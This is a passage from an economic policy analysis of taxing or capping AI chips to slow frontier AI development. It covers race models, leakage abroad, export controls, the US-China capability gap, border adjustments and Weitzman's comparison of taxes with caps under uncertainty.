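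A tax that halved compute would add about four months to the period, and developers that kept the same shares would spend those months learning at the usual rate. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Starting from full speed, one extra month would reduce the hazard by 0.083. Four extra months would reduce it by at most 0.34, because each further month reduces it by less. The chance of catastrophe would therefore fall to no lower than about 65 per cent.

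Developers might respond to the tax by moving compute from serving customers to research, which would cancel some of the delay. Gan finds that developers race mainly for commercial leadership, which they would still compete for under a chip tax. This finding partly follows from an assumption, because Gan sets the strength of that competition so that developers put half of their compute into research.

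Requiring more safety work has limited effect in the same model. If every developer had to raise the safety share of its compute from 5 to 25 per cent, learning would be only 1.6 times as fast, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. A common limit on the share of compute used for capability research, set in the developers' joint interest, would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4 per cent by lengthening the period to 69 months. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a scenario and assumes the returns to safety compute, so the ranking of the policies deserves more trust than the percentages.

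A slower race could also make it easier for developers to hold back voluntarily. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety advances at a fixed rate. They face danger only when the stronger firm's capability is ahead of safety. If the danger is then constant, both would rather keep pace with safety than race forever when

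yearly hazard ≥ profit growth when racing − profit growth when keeping pace

Suppose profits grow 4 per cent a year when both firms race and 2 per cent when they go no faster than safety work allows. They prefer restraint if the hazard is at least 2 per cent a year. If a tax cuts their top speed by a quarter, profits grow only 3 per cent when they race, so they prefer restraint at a hazard of 1 per cent. If the tax also slows safety work by a quarter, growth under restraint falls to 1.5 per cent, and the hazard must be at least 1.5 per cent for them to prefer it.

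Preferring joint restraint doesn't guarantee it, because each firm may fear that the other will carry on. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer. Their related paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models firms that can't restart once they stop. It similarly finds that neither firm may ever stop if each learns too slowly that its rival has stopped. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite in their one-round race, where making everyone's capability public raises the chance of disaster with two teams from 50 to 67 per cent. Unlike real developers, their teams can't respond to a rival's restraint. Sales records from a chip tax would show how much compute a rival had bought, but not whether it had paused a training run.

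### Charging for unsafe work instead of for chips

A flat chip tax slows careful and careless developers alike. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies penalties that apply only to careless developers. In its model, careful developers pay for precautions and advance one step a round. Careless developers skip this expense and advance *v* steps, but a careless winner may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains.

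If the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, developers choose safety on their own when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1 ÷ (3*v*). Below 1 − 1 ÷ *v*, speed is better even for the group. Between the two, everyone would be better off if all developers took precautions, but they tend not to. With *v* at 1.5, this range runs from 33 to 78 per cent.

Both limits depend on *v*, the speed of careless developers relative to careful ones. A flat tax that slowed everyone by the same proportion would leave *v* at 1.5, so neither limit would change. A penalty that slowed only the careless developers, reducing *v* to 1.2, would lower the upper limit to 72 per cent, and developers would choose safety in more cases.

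Jensen and colleagues describe these penalties and rewards as government taxes and subsidies, but in Han and colleagues' model the other developers apply them, and slow themselves down by doing so. Strong penalties reduce carelessness in the middle range but can hold back useful work when the risk is low. Rewards for careful developers avoid that problem, though they are usually no better than penalties in the middle range. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties once the danger is clearly high. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises later work in which developers can first make a voluntary safety commitment. Penalties that apply only where there is such a commitment greatly reduce unsafe conduct in the middle range without holding back low-risk work.

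A government could aim a chip tax in a similar way by refunding it on compute used for safety. In Jensen and colleagues' equations, this has a larger effect than taxing all compute. The table shows what happens to one developer's odds of avoiding a disaster, with α and β at 0.5:

| Compute the developer gives up | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all compute | × 0.84 | × 1.19 |
| Half of performance compute only | × 1.19 | × 1.68 |
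| Half of safety compute only | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |

If the refund keeps safety compute at its old level while performance compute halves, the odds improve whenever θ is above zero, so the government doesn't need to know whether θ is above α ÷ β. But the refund would be as easy to abuse as a tax credit for safety research. If it paid for work that mainly improves performance, it would speed up the race the tax was meant to slow.

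## What happens when only one country taxes chips

If only the United States taxed chips, an increase in compute abroad would offset part of the reduction by American developers. Economists call this leakage and measure it as the increase abroad divided by the reduction in the taxing country. If American purchases fall by 100,000 chips and foreign purchases rise by 40,000, leakage is 40 per cent.

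An American chip tax can shift compute abroad in three ways. Developers can put their data centres in a country without the tax. Foreign rivals can undercut American companies, win their customers and spend the income on chips. And weaker American demand can push down the price chip makers charge before tax, so foreigners buy more chips even if no data centre moves and no customer switches.

### Moving data centres and losing customers

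A 50 per cent tax on a $40,000 chip is $20,000, so a developer that needs 100,000 chips could save up to $2 billion by installing them abroad. ITIF reports that AI companies are already looking for foreign sites because of opposition to data centres at home, and that they have recently come to favour Brazil and Mexico.

There are limits to how much computing can move abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* points out that distant data centres respond more slowly to customers. This delay matters much less for training runs, which don't serve customers. A tax that applies only to chips on American soil could therefore push frontier training runs abroad, while the chips that serve American users remain in the country and are taxed.

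Chinese developers already compete on price. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Many Chinese models are also open, so an American company can run one on its own taxed chips without paying the developer. Money therefore goes to foreign developers mainly through the services they sell themselves.

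Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Even a small shift in sales would therefore matter to the Chinese companies. If 5 per cent of the two American developers' revenue moved to them, their revenue would rise by about half.

### How a home tax makes chips cheaper abroad

Suppose the taxing country buys 75 of every 100 chips. The price elasticity of demand is 1 everywhere, the elasticity of supply is 0.25, and the tax is 50 per cent. Let *p* be the seller's new price as a fraction of the old one. Purchases have to match what the factories supply, so

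75 ÷ (1.5*p*) + 25 ÷ *p* = 100 × *p*^0.25

and *p* is 0.79. Buyers at home pay 19 per cent more than before, tax included, and foreigners pay 21 per cent less. Home purchases fall from 75 chips to 63, or by 16 per cent. Foreign purchases rise from 25 to 31, or by 26 per cent. The world total falls by less than 6 per cent, and leakage is about 54 per cent.

A simpler formula gives nearly the same answer when the tax is small. If the seller's price falls by 1 per cent, foreigners buy *f* × *D* per cent of the world total more, where *f* is their share of purchases and *D* is their elasticity. Factories make *S* per cent less. Foreigners therefore take up

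leakage = (*f* × *D*) ÷ (*f* × *D* + *S*)

of the home country's cut, which is 50 per cent with these values. If supply is fixed, leakage is 100 per cent and the tax only moves chips from one country to another. If *S* rises to 1 as chip makers adjust their output, leakage falls to 20 per cent. This kind of leakage is therefore worst during a shortage. Moving data centres abroad takes time, so that kind of leakage probably gets worse over the years.

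Chips abroad may also be riskier than chips at home, for instance if foreign developers take fewer precautions. With leakage of 54 per cent, the tax increases total risk if an extra chip abroad adds more than about 1.9 times as much risk as a chip at home.

### How export controls change the result

A government can stop foreigners from buying the cheaper chips. The table shows what happens if it adds different measures to the 50 per cent home tax. In the second row, China buys 10 of the 25 foreign chips and can't buy more.

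| Added measure | Home purchases | Foreign purchases | World total | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16% | +26% | −5.6% | 54% |
| China held to its old purchases | −14% | +17% | −6.2% | 41% |
| All foreigners held to their old purchases | −10% | 0% | −7.3% | 0% |
| 25% tax on all chips sold abroad | −11% | +6% | −6.9% | 19% |
| 50% tax on all chips sold abroad | −8% | −8% | −7.8% | 0% |

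Export controls on China alone leave most of the leakage in place, because other countries buy the chips instead. Strict limits on all exports remove the leakage but weaken the tax's effect at home. Chip makers that can't sell more abroad cut their prices further, and American developers buy some of the chips that foreigners would have bought. A government mainly worried about its own frontier developers would therefore need a higher tax to slow them as much.

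### American and Chinese shares of compute

The 75 per cent in the example is close to the American share. Epoch AI's customs data, published in October 2026, suggest that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of GPU clusters put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. The two methods differ too much for the figures to show a trend.

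China can't quickly replace foreign chips with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce chips equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

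But Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had already brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, though the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI made one estimate from cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and another from evidence of their resale in China, and the two largely overlap.

Legal sales may grow too. In January 2026 the American government began considering licences to export chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could allow sales of up to a million chips, which on paper have more compute than Huawei will produce all year. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself until at least 2028. If an American tax left Nvidia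 with unsold chips, the company would have another reason to press for such licences.

### How far behind Chinese models are

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gives a smaller gap for leading open models, of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

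More recent evidence points the other way. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47.

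Other comparisons make the gap look tiny. Stanford's 2026 AI Index says it has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a similar result from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench test.

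A small difference in scores can represent months of work, particularly on a test where the leading models already score close to the maximum. Because the tax causes delay, the gap in months is a more useful measure than the gap in scores. It is probably between four and nine months, although outsiders can't compare companies' unreleased models.

### The January tariff

The 25 per cent tariff that the United States imposed in January 2026 is almost the opposite of a tax on domestic chip use. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry and the public sector, according to Reason. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the tariff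 as applying to chips "not intended for use in the United States".

Importers often get duty refunded when they re-export goods. The accounting firm EY (2026) notes that this order, in force since 15 January, allows no such refund, so the tariff works as an export tax.

A tax on foreign buyers reduces leakage, as the table's last two rows show, but the tariff applies only to chips that pass through the United States. It doesn't apply to a chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to a data centre in Malaysia. If Congress tried to slow American developers by removing the exemptions alone, domestic buyers would pay the 25 per cent tariff while most foreign buyers still paid nothing, so leakage would increase.

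### The remote-access rule

Chinese developers can use chips abroad without owning them, by renting them over the internet. Since 19 November 2026, data centres anywhere in the world have needed an American licence to use advanced American chips to provide large amounts of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't avoid the rule by splitting its work between them.

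The rule would block some of the leakage from an American chip tax, because cheaper chips in Malaysia would be less useful to Chinese developers. It may already be having an effect. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity.

American developers could use that spare capacity to escape a tax at home. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but this part doesn't apply to users with headquarters in the United States, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The rule therefore restricts Chinese developers but doesn't stop American ones from moving abroad.

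The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to say its export rules didn't cover providing compute as a service. The department had also supported a bill that would let it regulate such services, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to do so. The bill passed the House in January but stalled in the Senate.

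### The threatened tax on foreign data centres

The "tremendous tax" that Trump threatened on 20 November would make building data centres abroad less attractive to American companies. He justified the threat by saying that "China will take all of them", meaning the foreign data centres, according to Gulf News. He also warned against slowing construction at home.

If the United States taxed chips at home, a matching tax on American companies' foreign data centres would stop those companies from saving money by moving abroad. A tax on the foreign data centres alone would encourage them to build more in the United States, without slowing them down. In either case, foreign cloud companies could take over the sites and customers that the American companies gave up, and would pay less for chips if American demand fell. The tax would also have to cover rented compute, or American developers could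 avoid it by renting from those foreign companies.

Trump can't impose the tax alone. Tom's Hardware points out that only Congress can levy taxes and that the opposing party now controls both houses. The Straits Times reports that he had not yet told his own officials about the plan.

### Would the tax hand the lead to China?

ITIF also objects that an American tax would weaken the country's lead. NDTV reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made a similar argument about regulation after the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard.

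In the earlier example, if compute grows fivefold a year in both countries and models improve in step with it, a 50 per cent tax without export controls sets American developers back by 1.3 months and moves foreign ones forward by 1.7, so the American lead shrinks by three months. If export controls keep China's purchases at their old level, the lead shrinks by only about one month while chips are scarce. It shrinks by three months if supply becomes perfectly elastic, because American purchases then fall by a third.

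Losing three months would cut a nine-month lead to six months, but it would cut a four-month lead to one, which a single good Chinese model could erase. The reply that America has room to slow down therefore depends on the size of its lead and on how well the export controls work. It also assumes that the United States would use the lead to make AI safer, since a lead does little for safety if developers use all of it to stay ahead.

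The lead may shrink less than these figures suggest, because followers learn from the leader, for example by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If Chinese developers depend on American models in this way, a delay to the American models also delays the Chinese ones. If that dependence is complete, a three-month American delay sets both countries back three months and leaves the lead unchanged.

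The compute figures are consistent with Chinese developers depending somewhat on American models. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If compute grows fivefold each year, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute should be about 15 months behind, but Chinese models are usually only about seven months behind. Learning from American models could explain the difference, but so could good Chinese research, chips rented abroad, or the division of American compute among more competing developers.

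Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese laboratories dispute how much of their progress came from distillation, and Bloomberg Intelligence credits their skill at adapting models to the hardware they have. Distillation may also work better for some abilities than for others. The American and British institutes found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at attacking computer systems, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. American companies are now making distillation harder. If they succeed, China will fall further behind, but an American delay will also do less to slow China.

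The same tests found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with cyberattacks. A model can therefore be dangerous while it is still well behind the leading ones, which is a reason to care about leakage even if the United States stays ahead.

### Taxing chips at the source

The best answer to the objection is to collect the tax where companies make chips instead of where they use them. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* counts five countries in the critical part of the supply chain and only one supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits, the Dutch company ASML. If Taiwan taxed chips as they left TSMC's factories, a company could not avoid the tax by moving its data centre from Texas to Brazil.

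A 50 per cent tax on every chip reduces purchases by 8 per cent everywhere while supply is tight (last row of the table), so no country gains an advantage over another. The seller's price also falls by 28 per cent, so chip makers and their suppliers lose a third of their sales revenue, or about $143 billion a year on Nvidia's annualised data-centre sales of $430 billion. The government that collects the tax receives the same amount.

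The United States might be able to tax much of the world's AI compute on its own. Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of it, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Congress could tax these companies on all the chips they sell or use, wherever TSMC ships them. The Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, which could exempt American-made chips sold abroad. It is less clear that the ban covers chips shipped directly from Taiwan to another country, such as Brazil, and courts would probably have to decide.

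Huawei would not have to pay the tax. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's newest chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which does about 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar. If Nvidia passed on a 50 per cent tax in full, that advantage would fall to about 2.3 times. The two chips now offer about the same memory speed per dollar, so the tax would make Huawei's chip the better buy for the kinds of inference where memory speed matters more. But Huawei couldn't fill many extra orders until it got more memory.

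### What carbon taxes suggest

Climate policy is the closest precedent. When one region burns less oil, the world price falls and other regions burn more, just as with chips. Branger and Quirion's 2014 review of 25 economic modelling studies found estimates of carbon leakage from 5 to 25 per cent, with an average of 14. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) examined trade data and found no evidence that Europe's emissions trading system had caused leakage in manufacturing, though carbon prices were low at the time and many factories received free permits.

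While chip supply is tight, a chip tax in one country could push more activity abroad than a carbon tax would. A training run is also easier to move than a steelworks, and the trained model can be sent across a border as a computer file.

Governments can reduce leakage with a border adjustment, which charges importers about what domestic producers pay. The European Union's carbon border adjustment has applied to steel, cement and several other goods since January 2026. In the studies that Branger and Quirion reviewed, border adjustments reduced average carbon leakage from 14 to 6 per cent. Some leakage remains because fuel is still cheaper for other countries to burn at home.

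For AI, a border adjustment would have to charge for the compute used to train and run a foreign service. A $20,000 tax on a chip that runs for five years comes to about 46 cents an hour. A foreign developer that trained a model on 100,000 chips for 39 days would owe about $43 million before selling access to it in the United States, plus 46 cents for every chip-hour it used to serve American customers. That would remove much of the advantage of moving abroad and serving the American market from there.

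A US border charge on foreign AI services would depend on foreign companies' records, because customs officers can weigh steel but can't tell from a model's answers how many chips trained it. The charge also wouldn't affect a developer that sold nothing in the United States. European exporters have asked for refunds of carbon charges on goods they sell abroad, and American AI companies would probably want the chip tax refunded on their foreign sales. Such refunds would be a mistake if the tax is meant to reduce danger, because a model is no safer when its customers are foreign.

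### What an agreed tax would need

An international chip tax would need the countries that make chips to agree, but not necessarily those that buy them. The chip-making countries would have to define a taxable chip in the same way, preferably by its computing capacity. They would also need a minimum rate, or factories would move to the participating country with the lowest tax.

Deciding who gets the money is harder. If Taiwan collected all of it, American voters would be paying a foreign government for the chips in their own data centres. If the United States collected all of it, Taiwan would lose sales and get none of the revenue. Sharing the revenue could give both a reason to stay in the agreement, and the Netherlands could help to enforce it by refusing to supply chipmaking machines to factories that didn't pay the tax.

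A chip tax agreement could deal with countries that cheat by borrowing from the 2021 agreement on a 15 per cent minimum tax for large companies. Under that agreement, if one country taxes a company's profits at less than 15 per cent, others can collect the difference. Similarly, a country importing chips could charge any tax that the producing country had failed to collect. A government that undercut the minimum would then lose revenue without making its country's chips cheaper for customers.

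Members would also have to count chips reliably. Customs records can help if both the exporting and importing countries keep them. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Malaysia now plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

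Recent American policy makes international agreement on a chip tax less likely. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries that tax digital services (Tom's Hardware, *Trump wants digital taxes on U.S. services axed worldwide*). At least 18 countries had such taxes. A government that wanted a worldwide chip tax could use the same threats to get other countries to join, but those countries would have to believe that its next administration would keep the tax.

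## Taxing or capping when costs and dangers are uncertain

A government can tax chips and let buyers decide how many to buy, or it can cap the number of chips and let buyers bid up the price. If it knew exactly how much buyers value chips, it could get the same result either way. Suppose a tax of $20,000 a chip would cut purchases from 100 chips to 80. The government could instead auction 80 permits, and buyers would bid the price up to $20,000.

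In practice the government has to guess firms' costs, because firms know them better than any regulator does and, as Aldy and Armitage (2022) point out, have no reason to reveal them. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out whether controlling prices (as a tax does) or quantities (as a cap does) causes less damage when the guess is wrong. He thought economists vaguely preferred prices and most other people preferred quantities, and that economic theory gave little support to either preference.

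### What happens when the government guesses wrong

In this analysis, the government wants to control the number of chips that buyers give up. The marginal cost is what buyers lose by giving up one more chip, which is the most they would have paid for it minus its price. This cost rises as they give up more, because they start with the chips they value least. The marginal benefit is the expected harm to other people that giving up one more chip prevents.

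Suppose chips sell for $40,000 whatever the policy. The government expects buyers to take 100 chips without a tax or cap. It expects the first chip they give up to cost them $1,000 and each further chip to cost them $1,000 more than the one before, so the twentieth costs them $20,000. If giving up the twentieth chip also avoids $20,000 of harm, the government should set a tax of $20,000 per chip or a cap of 80 chips.

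But suppose the government has underestimated what buyers will pay by $10,000 a chip. Under the tax they buy 90 chips. Under the cap they still buy 80, but a permit costs $30,000. The loss from each mistake, compared with the best number of chips, depends on how quickly the marginal benefit falls:

| Fall in marginal benefit per chip given up | Best number of chips | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
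|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 88 | $2,500 | $40,000 |
| $4,000 | 82 | $160,000 | $10,000 |

The tax works well when the marginal benefit is nearly flat, because eager buyers can get ten extra chips that each do only slightly more harm than the ones before. If the marginal benefit is steep, those ten chips are very harmful, and the cap works well because it blocks their sale. The losses are the same if the government overestimates willingness to pay by $10,000.

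### Weitzman's formula

Let *c* be the slope of marginal cost, *b* the rate at which marginal benefit falls, and α the government's error about marginal cost. At the cap, one more chip is worth α more to buyers than the harm it does. The tax lets them buy α ÷ *c* more chips, which would gain α² ÷ *c* if every one of those chips were worth that much. But each extra chip is worth less to buyers and does more harm than the one before, which takes away (*b* + *c*) × α² ÷ (2*c*²). The difference is α² × (*c* − *b*) ÷ (2*c*²). If the errors average zero and have a variance of σ², then

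average advantage of the tax = σ² × (*c* − *b*) ÷ (2*c*²)

The tax does better than the cap when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit. If *c* is $1,000 and the error is $10,000 in either direction, the formula gives the tax a $37,500 advantage in the first row of the table and the cap a $150,000 advantage in the second.

The formula doesn't include uncertainty about the harm. Buyers respond to the price they pay, not the harm they cause, so a government that misjudges only the harm ends up with the same number of chips under a tax as under a cap. Adar and Griffin reached the same conclusion in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (1976).

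Weitzman noticed that a tax can go disastrously wrong more easily than a cap. If *c* is close to zero, a small error in estimating buyers' willingness to pay changes purchases enormously under a tax. The tax also does worse if the government is unsure how strongly buyers respond to price. In that case, it is better than a cap only if *c* is greater than *b* × (1 + δ²), where δ is the standard deviation of that response as a share of its average. Estimates of how chip buyers respond differ so much that δ could plausibly be 0.5, which would mean *c* has to be greater than 1.25 × *b*.

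### If everyone knows where the danger starts

For AI, felipecalerof recommends caps for harms that arrive suddenly at some level of compute, such as a loss of control, and taxes for harms that grow smoothly, such as unemployment. This follows from Weitzman's rule, because the marginal benefit of giving up a chip changes very sharply at such a threshold.

Suppose everyone knows that a catastrophe will happen if buyers take more than 85 chips. A cap of 85 prevents it, but a $20,000 tax may not, because buyers may take 90. The government could raise the tax to $25,000, which holds purchases to 85 if demand is high. If demand is lower than expected, the same tax cuts purchases to 65, which is 20 below the safe limit. If both cases are equally likely, buyers lose an average of $312,500 under the tax and $162,500 under the cap.

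The cap does better than the tax, but perhaps by less than one would expect. If the catastrophe would cost $10 million, both policies are worth more than $9.6 million, and the cap is worth less than 2 per cent more than the tax. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, found something similar in a model of the world economy and climate. When damage grew with the twelfth power of warming, so that three degrees did little harm and anything over four destroyed the economy, the best tax and the best cap each gained more than $34 trillion, and the cap gained about $600 billion more than the tax. Across all the levels of steepness he tried, the best cap never beat the best tax by more than 10 per cent. When damage grew only with the square of warming, the tax gained $138 billion and the cap $20 billion.

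One reason for the small difference is that a cap on emissions leaves the temperature uncertain. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a tonne of carbon causes, so the cap has to be stricter than necessary in most cases to be safe in the worst ones. A cap on chips has the same weakness. Suppose danger starts at a fixed level of capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the compute needed to reach that level falls to a ninth in two years. If they improve tenfold a year, it falls to a hundredth. A government that didn't know which to expect would have to set its cap about 11 times lower than the slower rate requires to be safe in both cases.

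Pizer's comparison also favors the tax by assuming that the government adopts the best possible one, which in the catastrophic case starts at $35 per tonne of carbon and passes $500 within 50 years. A legislature that would accept a strict cap might reject a tax that high, even if the two would cost companies about the same.

### If nobody knows where it starts

Now suppose that the catastrophe costs $1 million and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 110 chips. Each extra chip in that range has a one-in-50 chance of triggering the catastrophe, so each does $20,000 of expected harm, and the marginal benefit of cutting chips is flat. A tax of $20,000 per chip is then optimal whether buyers are keen or not, while a cap of 80 chips loses $50,000 relative to the tax in either case.

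Pizer describes uncertainty about the danger point as smearing the threshold. When he let the danger point vary around three degrees of warming, with a standard deviation of three degrees, expected damage could still become very large, but it rose gradually instead of jumping at one point. The case for a tax therefore holds again when the government is uncertain enough about where the danger point lies.

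How ignorant it has to be depends on the size of the catastrophe. If the government's uncertainty about the threshold follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* chips, then at its steepest

*b* = 0.24 × loss ÷ *s*²

With a loss of $1 million and *c* at $1,000, the tax is better everywhere on the curve if *s* is more than about 16 chips. With a loss of $100 million, *s* has to be more than about 156 chips, which is more than the whole market in the example. So the smearing argument is weakest for the worst disasters. For extinction risk, a tax would be justified if the threshold could be anywhere, but a rough idea of its location could be enough to favour a cap.

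Felipecalerof offers a different reason for a cap when the level is unknown. Limiting how fast compute can grow gives testers time to notice a dangerous capability before developers have gone far past it.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Weitzman's comparison covers the period before the government can revise its policy. If 90 chips turn out to be too many and the harm is reversible, the government can raise the tax to $30,000 the next year, and purchases fall to 80. If the harm is an irreversible catastrophe, a higher tax comes too late, so a government that plans to correct its tax as it learns is taking a larger risk than it seems.

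This favours a cap when the danger level is known, but not when it is unknown, because a cap, like a tax, may then allow more chips than is safe. In the example with a threshold between 60 and 110 chips, a cap of 80 has a 40 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. The tax has a 60 per cent chance if buyers are keen and a 20 per cent chance if they aren't, which also averages 40 per cent. Irreversible harm is a reason to make either policy stricter while people are still learning about the danger.

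### When the most valuable chips are also the most dangerous

The basic formula assumes that errors about cost and errors about harm are unrelated. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, questioned this assumption, which had led environmental economists to treat uncertainty about harm as irrelevant for two decades. Weitzman had allowed for a link in a footnote. If the two errors have a covariance of *v*, the formula becomes

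average advantage of the tax = σ² × (*c* − *b*) ÷ (2*c*²) − *v* ÷ *c*

For AI, the covariance between costs and dangers is probably positive. If models turn out to be more capable than the government expected, developers will pay more for chips than it expected, and the models are likely to be more dangerous. Under a tax, developers would therefore buy more chips when the danger is likely to be higher.

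In the first row of the earlier table, where the marginal benefit is nearly flat, the tax did better than the cap by $37,500. If the government also underestimates the harm by $5,000 a chip whenever it underestimates willingness to pay by $10,000, the cap does better by $12,500. Even if the marginal benefit were perfectly flat, the cap would do better whenever the harm rose by more than 50 cents for each extra dollar that buyers were willing to pay.

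High demand for chips could also go with less harm per chip. If customers pay more mainly because developers have made their models safer or more useful in medicine, it is an advantage that a tax lets purchases rise. But the main worry behind a tax on frontier development is capability itself, and I don't see how demand for the chips could rise for long unless models became more capable.

### When willingness to pay rises every year

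A fixed tax weakens as chips become more valuable. The table continues the same example, with willingness to pay rising by $10,000 a chip each year. Without any policy, purchases would rise from 100 chips to 130 over three years.

| Year | Purchases under a $20,000 tax | Permit price under a cap of 80 | Best policy if marginal benefit falls by $250 a chip | Best policy if it falls by $4,000 a chip |
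|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | $20,000 | 80 chips at $20,000 | 80 chips at $20,000 |
| 1 | 90 | $30,000 | 88 chips at $22,000 | 82 chips at $28,000 |
| 2 | 100 | $40,000 | 96 chips at $24,000 | 84 chips at $36,000 |
| 3 | 110 | $50,000 | 104 chips at $26,000 | 86 chips at $44,000 |

By the third year, buyers who pay the tax buy more chips than they did before it existed. The cap still limits purchases, but the resulting price gives companies a growing reason to evade the cap or lobby against it. Felipecalerof sees some merit in the tax letting purchases grow, since this relieves pressure that would build up under a fixed cap.

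A government that expects the increase can plan for it by raising the tax or the cap on a schedule. Unexpected growth is harder to handle. Parsons and Taschini (2011) find that the usual case for taxing greenhouse gases holds only if every shock to costs is temporary. A factory fire that makes chips scarce for six months is a temporary shock, but a discovery that makes each chip more useful to developers has a lasting effect. Much of the uncertainty about AI demand is about lasting changes, so the argument for a tax is weaker here than it appears in a single-year model.

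### Harm that builds up over time

Economists who prefer carbon taxes often point out that carbon dioxide accumulates. One year's emissions add little to what is already in the air, so the harm from an extra tonne hardly depends on how much people emit that year. This makes the marginal benefit of cutting emissions nearly flat.

Chips accumulate as carbon does, but much faster. *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 2000) finds that a tax is better than a cap when the best policy cuts emissions by less than about 40 per cent, unless the existing stock is less than 20 times the yearly flow or costs and benefits diverge by more than 10 per cent a year. When the stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, the stock at the start is only two-thirds of what companies add during the year. This is far below 20 times, so the comparison with carbon gives little reason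 to prefer a chip tax.

Karp and Hoel (2001) report that earlier studies of accumulating pollutants found a stronger case for quotas over taxes when damage is steeper and when the pollutant decays more slowly. With AI, the models and algorithms that accumulate may matter more than the chips. Chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, but a trained model can last as long as someone keeps a copy, and a published algorithm doesn't decay at all.

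### When the government doesn't know which buyers are dangerous

A government may have a fair idea of the average harm per chip without knowing which buyers cause it. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Kang (2026) studies a regulator that wants the best result in the worst case and can use any schedule of charges, including one that rises with the size of the purchase. For a harmful good, the best policy is a cap on how much each buyer may have, with no tax below the cap.

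In a hypothetical market, nine buyers have 5 chips each and a tenth has 55. The harm per chip, averaged across the ten buyers, is $20,000. If all the buyers are equally dangerous per chip, the total harm is $2 million. If the largest buyer causes all the harm, at $200,000 a chip, the total is $11 million. A cap of 30 chips per buyer would cut that worst case to $6 million without affecting the other nine. A tax that made everyone buy a fifth less would cut it only to $8.8 million.

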